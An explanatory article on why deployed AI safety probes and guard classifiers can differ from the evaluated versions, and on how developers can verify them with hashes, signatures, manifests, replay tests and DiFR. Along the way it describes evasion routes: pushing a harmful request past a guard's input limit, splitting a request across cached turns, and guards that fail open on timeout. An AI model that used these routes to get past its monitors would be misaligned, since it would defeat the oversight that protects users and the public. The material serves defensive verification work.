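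*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that training a shared guard on a new threat can also make it worse at detecting old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The paper proposes training a separate classifier for each new threat, leaving the others frozen and updating only the router that decides which classifier sees an input. A bad router could still send an old kind of attack to the wrong classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* instead describes retraining on all the data the developers have kept and requiring a score of at least 95 on the new scenario before deployment. It reports that general performance held up.

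Checking for lost protections takes many test prompts. If a new version catches all of 100 stored attacks in a category, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks without a miss, by the same formula that gave Gao's minimum numbers of benign examples, or 4,186 for a guard with fourteen categories. A developer who repeats this every week also has to keep refreshing the tests, because choosing between many versions on the same prompts gradually makes the results too optimistic.

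To respond to an urgent threat, a developer can leave the tested guard in place and add a small classifier, blocking a request if either one flags it. The combination catches everything the old guard caught. Its false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two rates, so if each flags 0.1% of benign requests, the combination may block up to 0.2% of them until the next full release.

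## How can the served system differ from the tested one by accident?

An operator can load exactly the weights, threshold and policy that the developer tested and still run a different safeguard. The serving code also formats the prompt, selects the probe's inputs, and determines what happens when a classifier returns no result. A mistake in any of these steps can change the verdict even when the artifact files are identical.

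### Templates and system text

Some mistakes happen before the model computes anything. For example, a template with the wrong markers still produces valid tokens, so nothing crashes. But each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so a probe gets different activations for every token after the mistake. This mistake doesn't affect a guard classifier, but the guard has its own template, which the operator can also get wrong.

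With the wrong setting, a tokeniser can also split the marker for the start of a user's turn into ordinary text tokens, instead of encoding it as the usual single reserved token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that this difference changes how models behave, with similar results on two inference engines.

Some templates insert a default system message if the caller doesn't send one. The invented three-token prompt from the first section had an average score of 2.7, above the threshold of 2.5. If the template adds three tokens that each score 0, and the serving code includes them in the average, the score falls to 1.35 and the prompt passes. A probe that reads only the user's words avoids this dilution, but the system text can still change the activations of those words.

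In July 2025, outdated system text changed the behaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly added retired instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed the problem the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

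xAI ran experiments on the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that the company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model.

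A guard that took only the user's post and Grok's reply as input wouldn't have received the faulty instructions, though it could still have flagged the replies. Because the instructions came in through upstream code, comparing the stored prompt file with an approved copy might have shown no difference.

An earlier Grok incident, in May 2025, involved a deliberate change. The chatbot made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, and xAI said an employee had bypassed code review to modify it. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company didn't disclose what the employee had changed. Grok's responses attributed the claims to its system prompt, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

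### The wrong layer or token

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the same number can refer to two different layers. Entry 0 in the list of activations is the input to the first layer, so entry 16 is the output of the sixteenth. But the list of layers starts with the first layer as number 0, so code attached to layer number 16 reads the output of the seventeenth.

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, because each layer adds a change to the vector it receives. A probe applied one layer away from the layer it was trained on may therefore still rank prompts well, even though its threshold no longer fits. An operator who checked only AUROC could miss the mistake.

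Mistakes in token selection may appear only when the server handles several requests at once. vLLM joins the tokens of all requests in a batch into one list. If a developer tests one prompt at a time, code that takes the last entry in the list finds the right token. With eight requests in the batch, the last entry belongs to the eighth user, and the code could give all eight users the eighth user's score.

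Engines may also process a long prompt in several chunks. A probe that averages over all tokens then needs to keep a running total across chunks. Without it, the system might score only the final chunk and miss a harmful request near the beginning.

### Cut-off text and missing verdicts

If a guard accepts at most 512 tokens and the serving code silently truncates longer inputs, an attacker can put the harmful request after token 512. The guard may then correctly classify the text it receives as safe.

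Output limits cause a different problem. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school math problems and changed only the maximum answer length.

| Maximum new tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A guard that reasons before giving its verdict can hit the same kind of limit. In a separate test with a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode used all 256 tokens for reasoning and produced no final answer. If a guard did this, the serving code would have to treat the missing verdict as either safe or unsafe, and a developer who tested with a higher limit might never have seen the problem.

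The served system can also differ from the tested one in the code that reads the verdict. Verma scored one saved set of answers with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A guard like Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", so code that only searches for the string "safe" would find it in both answers and let everything through.

### Why do identical weights give different outputs?

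Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this order changes on a busy server. A graphics processor has many cores and runs a small program, called a kernel, for each operation. With a large batch, each core can do the whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using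 the server.

The order varies, and a single user sees different results, because the other requests to the server keep changing. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces the same results. A common explanation is that parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines argues that this is not the cause, because generating text doesn't normally require operations that depend on which core finishes first.

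To measure the effect, the researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

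The researchers then used batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels made serving slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions.

### When is the difference just noise?

For a probe on the prompt, rounding usually moves the score only slightly. In the earlier example of normally distributed benign scores and a threshold of 2.33, suppose rounding moves each score by at most 0.01. About 0.05% of benign prompts score close enough to the threshold for their verdict to change. Some scores move up and others down, so the false-positive rate barely changes. A template mistake that added 1 to every score, however, would multiply the false-positive rate by about nine.

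This fits Shire and Kim's result that using a different type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 1%. A classifier applied to the model's answer can be less stable, because one different token can completely change the rest of the answer.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size also changes refusals. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automatic scoring found a changed result in 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of comparisons on ordinary tasks. A manual review of 63 candidate changes found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected overall rate was about 0.16%, though it relies on one reviewer's judgment.

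In a larger test of 15 models, the rate varied from 0% to 2.39%, and models whose text changed more often also changed their refusals more often. Responses changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. The scoring was automatic, so many of these changes may be scoring mistakes too.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the batch size had previously changed the result. Standard vLLM produced 22 changes, and batch-invariant kernels produced none. This is good evidence that vLLM's standard kernels caused those changes, but all 55 cases came from small models on one type of hardware.

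Deliberate randomness in choosing tokens has a larger effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that a single answer gave the same safety verdict as repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% with greedy decoding and 90.3% at the most random setting. A developer who tests each prompt once before and after a software change could therefore mistake ordinary sampling differences for a fault.

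Some differences between engines are too large to dismiss as noise. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same model weights on different engines and found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points. Two engines gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Verma adds that jailbreak success in the same study varied by 8.9 points, and attributes the differences partly to engine defaults that an operator can correct and partly to rounding.

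Different wording alone doesn't prove a fault, though. Verma found that changing only the attention code within one engine altered the output text for 39% to 55% of prompts. An operator needs to know how many verdicts changed and whether they mostly changed in one direction.

Lower precision can also disable a probe completely. One common 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504, so a larger activation becomes infinite. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is a special value called "not a number". In most programming languages, s(x) ≥ T is false when s(x) has that value, so the system lets the prompt through.

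### Cached conversations

Prefix caching can hide text from a probe even without steering, because the engine doesn't recompute activations for the cached part of a conversation. If 1,950 of a conversation's 2,000 tokens are cached, code that reads the activations gets only the last 50. A user could describe a weapon in one message and write "continue" in the next, and the probe would score little more than "continue".

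A developer who tests every conversation with an empty cache wouldn't see this. The serving system can prevent it by storing the probe's running score with the cached text. If the operator replaces the probe, the system has to discard the old scores.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A request can also reach the wrong server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

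| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing to servers set up for million-token prompts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A misconfiguration that sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not given |
| A compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from late August | Not given |

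The routing fault affected more requests after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. During the incident, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many more, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server. The share of requests sent to the wrong type of server peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

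The compiler bug had a longer history. Two parts of the system calculated token probabilities at different precisions and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning on debugging tools could also change whether the bug appeared.

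The postmortem covers answer quality, but similar faults could affect safeguards. A probe fitted on one server configuration might receive different activations on another. If the other server ran a different model, the probe's scores could be meaningless. The two token-selection bugs occurred after the model had processed the prompt, so they would not have affected a probe on the prompt, but a classifier on the answer might have received Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence.

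Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the problems users reported harder to reproduce.

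A fault of this size barely changes the average. If a safeguard normally catches 80% of attacks but stops working for 0.8% of requests, it still catches 79.4% overall. A test with a few hundred attacks couldn't detect that difference. But with the same routing, an attacker who reached a faulty server would probably stay on it and could send one harmful request after another.

### Safeguards that stop without an error

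A guard classifier may take too long to return a verdict when the server is busy. The serving code then has to either refuse the request or let it through unchecked. Letting it through keeps the product working, so users have no reason to complain.

In a cascade, this choice matters a lot even though it affects a small share of traffic. Anthropic's system can refuse only the 5.5% or so of exchanges that the probe sends to the guard. If the guard stopped responding and the system let those exchanges through, the safeguard would block nothing. If the system refused them all, it would block about 110 times as many exchanges as usual. One compromise is to use the probe's score alone during an outage, with a separate threshold that the developer has already tested.

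The clearest public case of an inactive safeguard came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

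The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system left no record of what it should have flagged. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors may use the model differently, but zero flags would still have looked suspicious to anyone who counted those platforms separately.

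After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search all the contractors' messages for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the search could have missed harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise.

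*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, also notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low" because of the gap. The company hadn't considered the feedback platforms in its February report.

The Next Web reports that a few contractors also exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed the access on the day it received an outside tip and now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist.

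## How can a developer check that the served artifacts are the evaluated ones?

A developer can compare the files or the behaviour, but neither comparison can replace the other. If a serving system loads the evaluated probe but skips the standardisation step, it can flag different prompts even though every file is unchanged. Files can also differ while behaviour stays almost the same. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) found that one compiler setting changed the bytes of a quantised model's file but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

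### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing the threshold T in a configuration file from 2.5 to 2.6 gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as the original. If the developer hashes the files at evaluation and the serving system hashes the files it loads, comparing the hashes shows whether the bytes match.

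However, someone who can replace the probe file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature protects against this because an attacker without the developer's private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed file. The developer signs with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore, a framework for signing software, hashes the content and then signs the hash.

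*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing one terabyte takes more than eight minutes. A linear probe with 4,096 32-bit weights is only 16 kilobytes, so a server can check its probe files every time it starts.

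### An example manifest

A manifest is a record of the version and hash of every component the developer evaluated together. This example is invented, and its hashes are shortened to four digits.

| Component | Recorded value | SHA-256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | model-v7, 16-bit | 4be1… |
| LoRA add-on | support-v3, loaded separately | 90c7… |
| Tokeniser | tokeniser-v2 | d2f8… |
| Chat template | template-v5, default system message on | 17aa… |
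| Layer | Output of the sixteenth layer, counting from one | |
| Pooling rule | Mean over the tokens of the user's message | |
| Probe weights | probe-v12, w and b | c35e… |
| Standardisation statistics | Means and standard deviations for probe-v12 | 6b09… |
| Threshold | 2.5 on the raw score, flag if equal or higher | |
| Calibration set | 5,000 benign prompts, target rate 1% | fe41… |
| Guard and policy | guard-v4 with policy-v9, refuse if no verdict | 0d7c…, a816… |
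| Inference engine | Engine version, hardware type and full settings file | 52be… |
| Evaluation report | report-41 | e97d… |

Some entries need a description as well as a number, because "layer 16" and "threshold 2.5" are ambiguous. An operator who resets the threshold can use the hash of the calibration set to confirm that the prompts are the original ones, and the developer can publish the hash without publishing the prompts.

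Developers often don't name the inference engine they used. Verma cites a 2026 survey of machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the engine. Among the papers that did release code, a third of the repositories didn't specify which other software the code needed.

The evaluation report can list the hashes of the components, and the developer can then add the report's hash to the manifest and sign the manifest. The report can't contain the manifest's hash because the manifest contains the report's hash.

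The serving code also has to take its settings from the manifest. If the code also hard-codes T = 2.5, changing T in the manifest will have no effect, even though every hash will still match. The operator can find servers that missed an update by having each one log the hash of its manifest with every request. The operator could also use these logs to find a platform where someone had switched the classifiers off, if the switch was in the settings file.

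### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) followed in June.

An OMS signature is a separate file containing a signed list of every file in a release and its hash. The release can include weights, configuration files, tokenisers and datasets, so a developer could add a probe and its threshold without changing the format. Signers can use a company's existing certificates, a key pair, or Sigstore's keyless option, in which they log in through an identity provider instead of managing a long-lived key.

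The June announcement also describes an optional section for custom fields, which was not yet supported. OpenSSF planned to add information such as training data sources, model version and hardware. Until a tool supports such fields, a developer can save the manifest above as an ordinary file and sign it with the other files.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models. The command includes the expected signer's email address, because a valid signature from an unknown person proves very little. It also excludes two version-control paths. An operator who copies such a command should check the exclusions, since a changed file in an excluded path would go unnoticed.

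OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model, including when a team selects it for deployment. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, found that signature checking at the serving end was still manual. The closest automatic system it describes checks the signature before a model's containers start, but only if the operator has labelled those containers for checking. Sigstore's package page for the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classifies it as alpha.

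### What does a valid signature leave open?

A signature covers only the files on its list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through chat templates and other small files that people often change after the weights have been signed. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at inference time stops this attack, but the paper reports that public model hubs rarely do this.

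Quantisation creates a similar gap. Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantised file that a third party made from the developer's weights. The developer's signature covers the original weights, while a signature from the third party shows who published the quantised file. Neither signature shows that the file came from those weights, and a dishonest publisher could also sign a backdoored file.

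A developer could check by quantising the original weights again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised weights. None recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and rounding settings, partly because the format has no field for it.

The environment matters because quantisation software searches for the scaling factor that loses the least information in each block of weights. A tiny rounding difference can change which factor the software picks, and therefore the stored numbers. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one type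 of processor and five of eight on another.

A file that is almost identical to the evaluated one can still be unsafe. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker who spread changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without making the file distinguishable from one with ordinary rounding differences. That is 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion parameters. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to the model's token embeddings.

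A developer can avoid most of this by quantising the model once, then evaluating and signing the quantised file. The signature still doesn't show that the evaluation was sound or that the serving code uses the files correctly. Sharif, in a proposal that is not yet a standard, points out that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the answers a model produces.

### A release test for behaviour

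To check behaviour, the developer has to send requests through the real serving system. The steps below are ordered from least to most effort. This order is a reasonable one based on known faults, but it is not a published standard.

1. Send stored prompts and compare the tokens, activations and scores with those from the evaluation.
2. Send known harmful prompts, and stop the release if the system misses any of them.
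3. Count the flags on stored benign prompts at the deployed threshold.
4. Run the new release in shadow deployment on live traffic.
5. Release it to a small share of users, then to more.
6. Keep the old release ready, so that the operator can restore the model and its safeguards together.

The stored prompts in the first step show where a fault lies, because each stage of the calculation depends on the one before.

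| First result that differs | Likely causes |
| --- | --- |
| Input tokens | Chat template, tokeniser, default system message |
| Activations of individual tokens | Checkpoint, precision, LoRA add-on, layer, steering |
| Pooled activation | Pooling rule, token selection, cached or split prompts |
| Score | Standardisation statistics, probe weights |
| Verdict | Threshold, code that acts on the score |

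If the server returns the right pooled activation for the invented prompt from the first section, but a score of 5.5 instead of 2.7, the template and the model are probably fine, and the serving code has skipped standardisation. A test that compared only verdicts would miss this, because both scores exceed 2.5.

Input tokens are whole numbers and must match exactly, but activations and scores need a tolerance for rounding. To set it, the developer can run the evaluated system many times under every condition the operator considers acceptable and record the largest difference. If scores from these runs differ by at most 0.01, a tolerance of 0.02 leaves some room. The developer should then introduce faults on purpose, such as reading the neighbouring layer or dropping the system message, and confirm that each one causes a difference larger than the tolerance.

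Short prompts sent one at a time will miss many faults, so the stored set should include a batch of requests of different lengths, a long conversation whose beginning is already in the cache, a prompt that the engine processes in chunks, and a prompt that exceeds the guard's input limit.

The harmful prompts in the second step should score well above the threshold, so that rounding can't change their verdicts. They test whether the safeguard is switched on, and the developer should confirm both the refusal and the log entry. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for almost a year without either, and sending one such prompt through them could have exposed the problem.

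Test prompts can also miss faulty servers. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers at random, 20 test prompts have only about a 15% chance of reaching one. The operator should directly test every server, or at least every configuration.

### Counting flags on benign prompts

Suppose the false-positive rate should be p and the developer tests n fresh benign prompts. The expected number of flags is np, with a standard deviation of

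√(np(1 − p)).

With 5,000 prompts and a flag rate of 1%, the developer should expect 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 100, seven standard deviations higher. With an alarm at 70 flags, a false alarm and a missed doubling would each happen less than 1% of the time.

With 200 prompts, the expected number of flags is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4. Doubling the flag rate raises the expected number only to 4. An alarm set at four flags would go off about 14% of the time for a healthy system, and would fail to go off about 43% of the time for a system with twice the proper rate.

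| Benign prompts | Target rate | Expected flags | Standard deviation | Expected flags if the rate doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 7.0 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 7.1 | 100 |

The developer should also set a lower limit. If the rate halves, 5,000 prompts will give about 25 flags instead of 50, which may mean that the safeguard is missing attacks too.

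When the model and safeguards are supposed to be unchanged, the developer can rerun the evaluation prompts and compare individual verdicts. In the earlier example, rounding could change the verdict on two or three benign prompts in 5,000, so 20 changed verdicts would point to a fault even if the total stayed at 50.

After a deliberate model update, many verdicts may change for good reasons. The total count is then more useful, along with the estimated-rate check.

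### Shadow deployment and staged release

Stored prompts can't cover everything users send, so an operator can also use shadow deployment, which sends the same live requests to the old and new releases, and compare their flags. If the new release includes a new model, the operator has to run that model on copies of the requests and discard its answers. A shadow copy of an agent must not send emails or edit files, so it needs simulated tools, which means the test will cover less of its behaviour.

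During a staged release, real users depend on the new safeguards. Small stages can reveal crashes and large faults quickly, but they produce few refusals. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them. If 1% of traffic goes to the new release, the operator should expect five refusals a day from it, and a doubling to ten could be chance. Collecting about 50 refusals would take ten days at that stage, or one day with 10% of traffic.

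The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old release, such as one missed harmful test prompt or a flag count outside the agreed range. Otherwise, people under pressure to launch may explain away a bad result.

### Restoring the model and safeguards together

Restoring only the old model can be worse than restoring nothing. Suppose an update raised every probe score by 1, and the developer moved the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 to match. The operator then finds a fault in the new model and restores the old one, but keeps the new threshold. With the score distributions from the earlier example, the probe now catches 37.1% of harmful prompts instead of 74.9%. The false-positive rate also falls, so user complaints wouldn't reveal the problem.

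To prevent this, the operator should switch whole manifests rather than individual files. The old release needs its own checkpoint, template, probe, threshold and engine settings, and the server has to discard any cached activations and running scores from the new release. Rehearsing the switch before launch, then repeating the first three tests, would reveal a missing file while there is still time to find it.

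Sometimes the operator can't simply go back to the old release, because the new one includes a guard against an attack that people are already using or a policy that a new law requires. The developer could then combine the new text guard with the old model and probe. That combination is a third release, with its own manifest and tests. If the developer prepares it before launch, nobody has to assemble it during an incident.

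### Replaying answers with DiFR

Reference prompts show only how a server handled the test, but faults can appear later or affect only some requests. A developer could regenerate a sample of live answers on a trusted machine and compare the results. However, rounding differences would make many answers from the evaluated artifacts fail an exact comparison.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this by checking each token separately. The method, short for "divergence from reference", works as follows:

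1. The server generates an answer and keeps the prompt, the tokens and the random seed.
2. A trusted copy of the model reads the whole exchange in one pass and calculates a score, or logit, for every possible token at each position.
3. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen after the same preceding text.
4. The checker measures how far the served token fell short of that choice, and averages the result over many tokens.

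Many inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. If ℓ_i is the logit for token i, g_i is its noise and τ is the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, the margin for a served token c is

δ = max_i(ℓ_i + τg_i) − (ℓ_c + τg_c).

Suppose two tokens have logits of 4.0 and 3.8, noise of 0.1 and 0.3, and a temperature of 1. Both totals are 4.1, so a tiny rounding difference can determine which token the server chooses, and δ is close to 0 either way. If the server chose a third token with a total of 1.1, δ is 3, which rounding is unlikely to explain. Values of δ above a fixed maximum are reduced to that maximum so that a few tokens don't dominate the average.

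Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. They varied the graphics processors and how the work was divided between them to measure differences between honest servers, then introduced faults. For the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table shows AUROC, which here measures how well the average margin distinguishes groups of tokens generated by faulty servers from those generated by honest ones.

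| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored keys and values at 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The 300-token results are weaker when only false-positive rates below 1% count. They are then 0.977 for 4-bit weights and 0.587 for 8-bit keys and values, where 0.5 is still chance. The method needs so many tokens because a slightly faulty server still chooses the same token as the reference more than 95% of the time.

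When the checker's hardware matched the server's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. An average can miss rare faults, however. The researchers simulated a bug that picked at random between the model's top two choices for 1% of tokens. The average margin failed to detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the largest margins detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. A developer worried about faults like Anthropic's token-selection bugs should therefore track both measures.

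Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM gave an average margin of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights. The researchers left those runs out of their main set of honest results. Including them would have made real faults harder to detect.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead of tokens. The server multiplies each activation by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a few, and the checker does the same to the trusted copy's activations. This detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens. However, it requires changes to the serving software and doesn't show whether the server sampled its tokens correctly. A developer using a probe would want to compare activations at the layer the probe reads.

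The researchers also tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two were close to their advertised precision and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. DiFR can therefore detect a template mismatch, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

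DiFR requires the model's weights and the exact rules for choosing tokens. The study didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. DiFR checks only the model's own output. If an operator switched off a probe or changed its threshold, the model would choose the same tokens, so DiFR wouldn't detect the change. It could reveal a missing steering vector, because steering changes the logits. A developer could also apply DiFR separately to a guard that generates text.

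### How far could a safety score move?

DiFR can show that a server differs from the reference, but not whether the difference makes the model less safe. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, estimate the highest and lowest values a previously measured safety score could have on the new system, without having people or another model judge a new set of answers.

The developer samples answers from the evaluated system and calculates how likely the served system is to give each one. The ratio L is the probability on the served system divided by the probability on the evaluated one. Suppose ten sampled answers have the ratios

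1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6.

The ten ratios add up to 10. If the evaluated system complied with a harmful request in one of the ten answers, its compliance rate was 10%. The served system's rate is at most 1.5/10 = 15%, if that answer had the highest ratio, 1.5, and at least 0.6/10 = 6%, if it had the lowest, 0.6. The same ratios give limits for any other score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the prompt and the answer.

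Kulynych and Asoodeh tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evaluated system ran on Hugging Face's software at 16 bits, and the three served systems ran on vLLM with the original weights, 8-bit quantisation and 4-bit quantisation. They used 100 to 200 harmful requests from each of three public benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had complied.

The change to vLLM alone gave a fairly narrow range, within 5 percentage points of the original rate on one benchmark, StrongREJECT. Quantisation gave a wide range. On HarmBench, the 4-bit model's actual rate was close to the bottom of its range, so a wide range can reflect a real change. The researchers suggest treating a wide range as a sign that the model may need a new safety evaluation.

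The limits are loose partly because L multiplies the ratios of all the tokens, so small differences compound in long answers. If the logarithm of each token's ratio typically varies by 0.01 and the tokens are independent, the ratio for a 512-token answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.25. That factor rises to about 9.6 if the logarithm varies by 0.1.

Small samples are another problem. With 200 answers and a failure rate of 0.5%, the upper limit depends on the single largest ratio, and the served system may fail in ways that never appeared in the sample. The limits also apply only to the average over a fixed set of requests, not to any particular request or to new kinds of traffic.

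A developer could use the method to put an upper limit on how much a text guard's flag rate on the model's answers might change, since the guard gives the same verdict on the same text. The method doesn't work for a probe, because the served system can produce different activations, and therefore a different score, for the same words.

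## What can outsiders verify?

A developer can hash files and replay test prompts because it controls the servers. Customers and researchers usually have only the published documents and the API. To rely on a safety report, they need a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the published evaluation to the exact system that answers their requests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such a link at nine companies that offer their own models and didn't find a complete one at any.

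### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users get. A new safety classifier or routing rule counts even if the weights stay the same.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 were scored on 29 questions, based on public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. Out of a possible 37 points, totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

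| Practice | Companies out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Gives models dated or versioned names in the API | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the fixed version that it evaluated | 1 |
| Ties its usage policy to a specific version | 0 |
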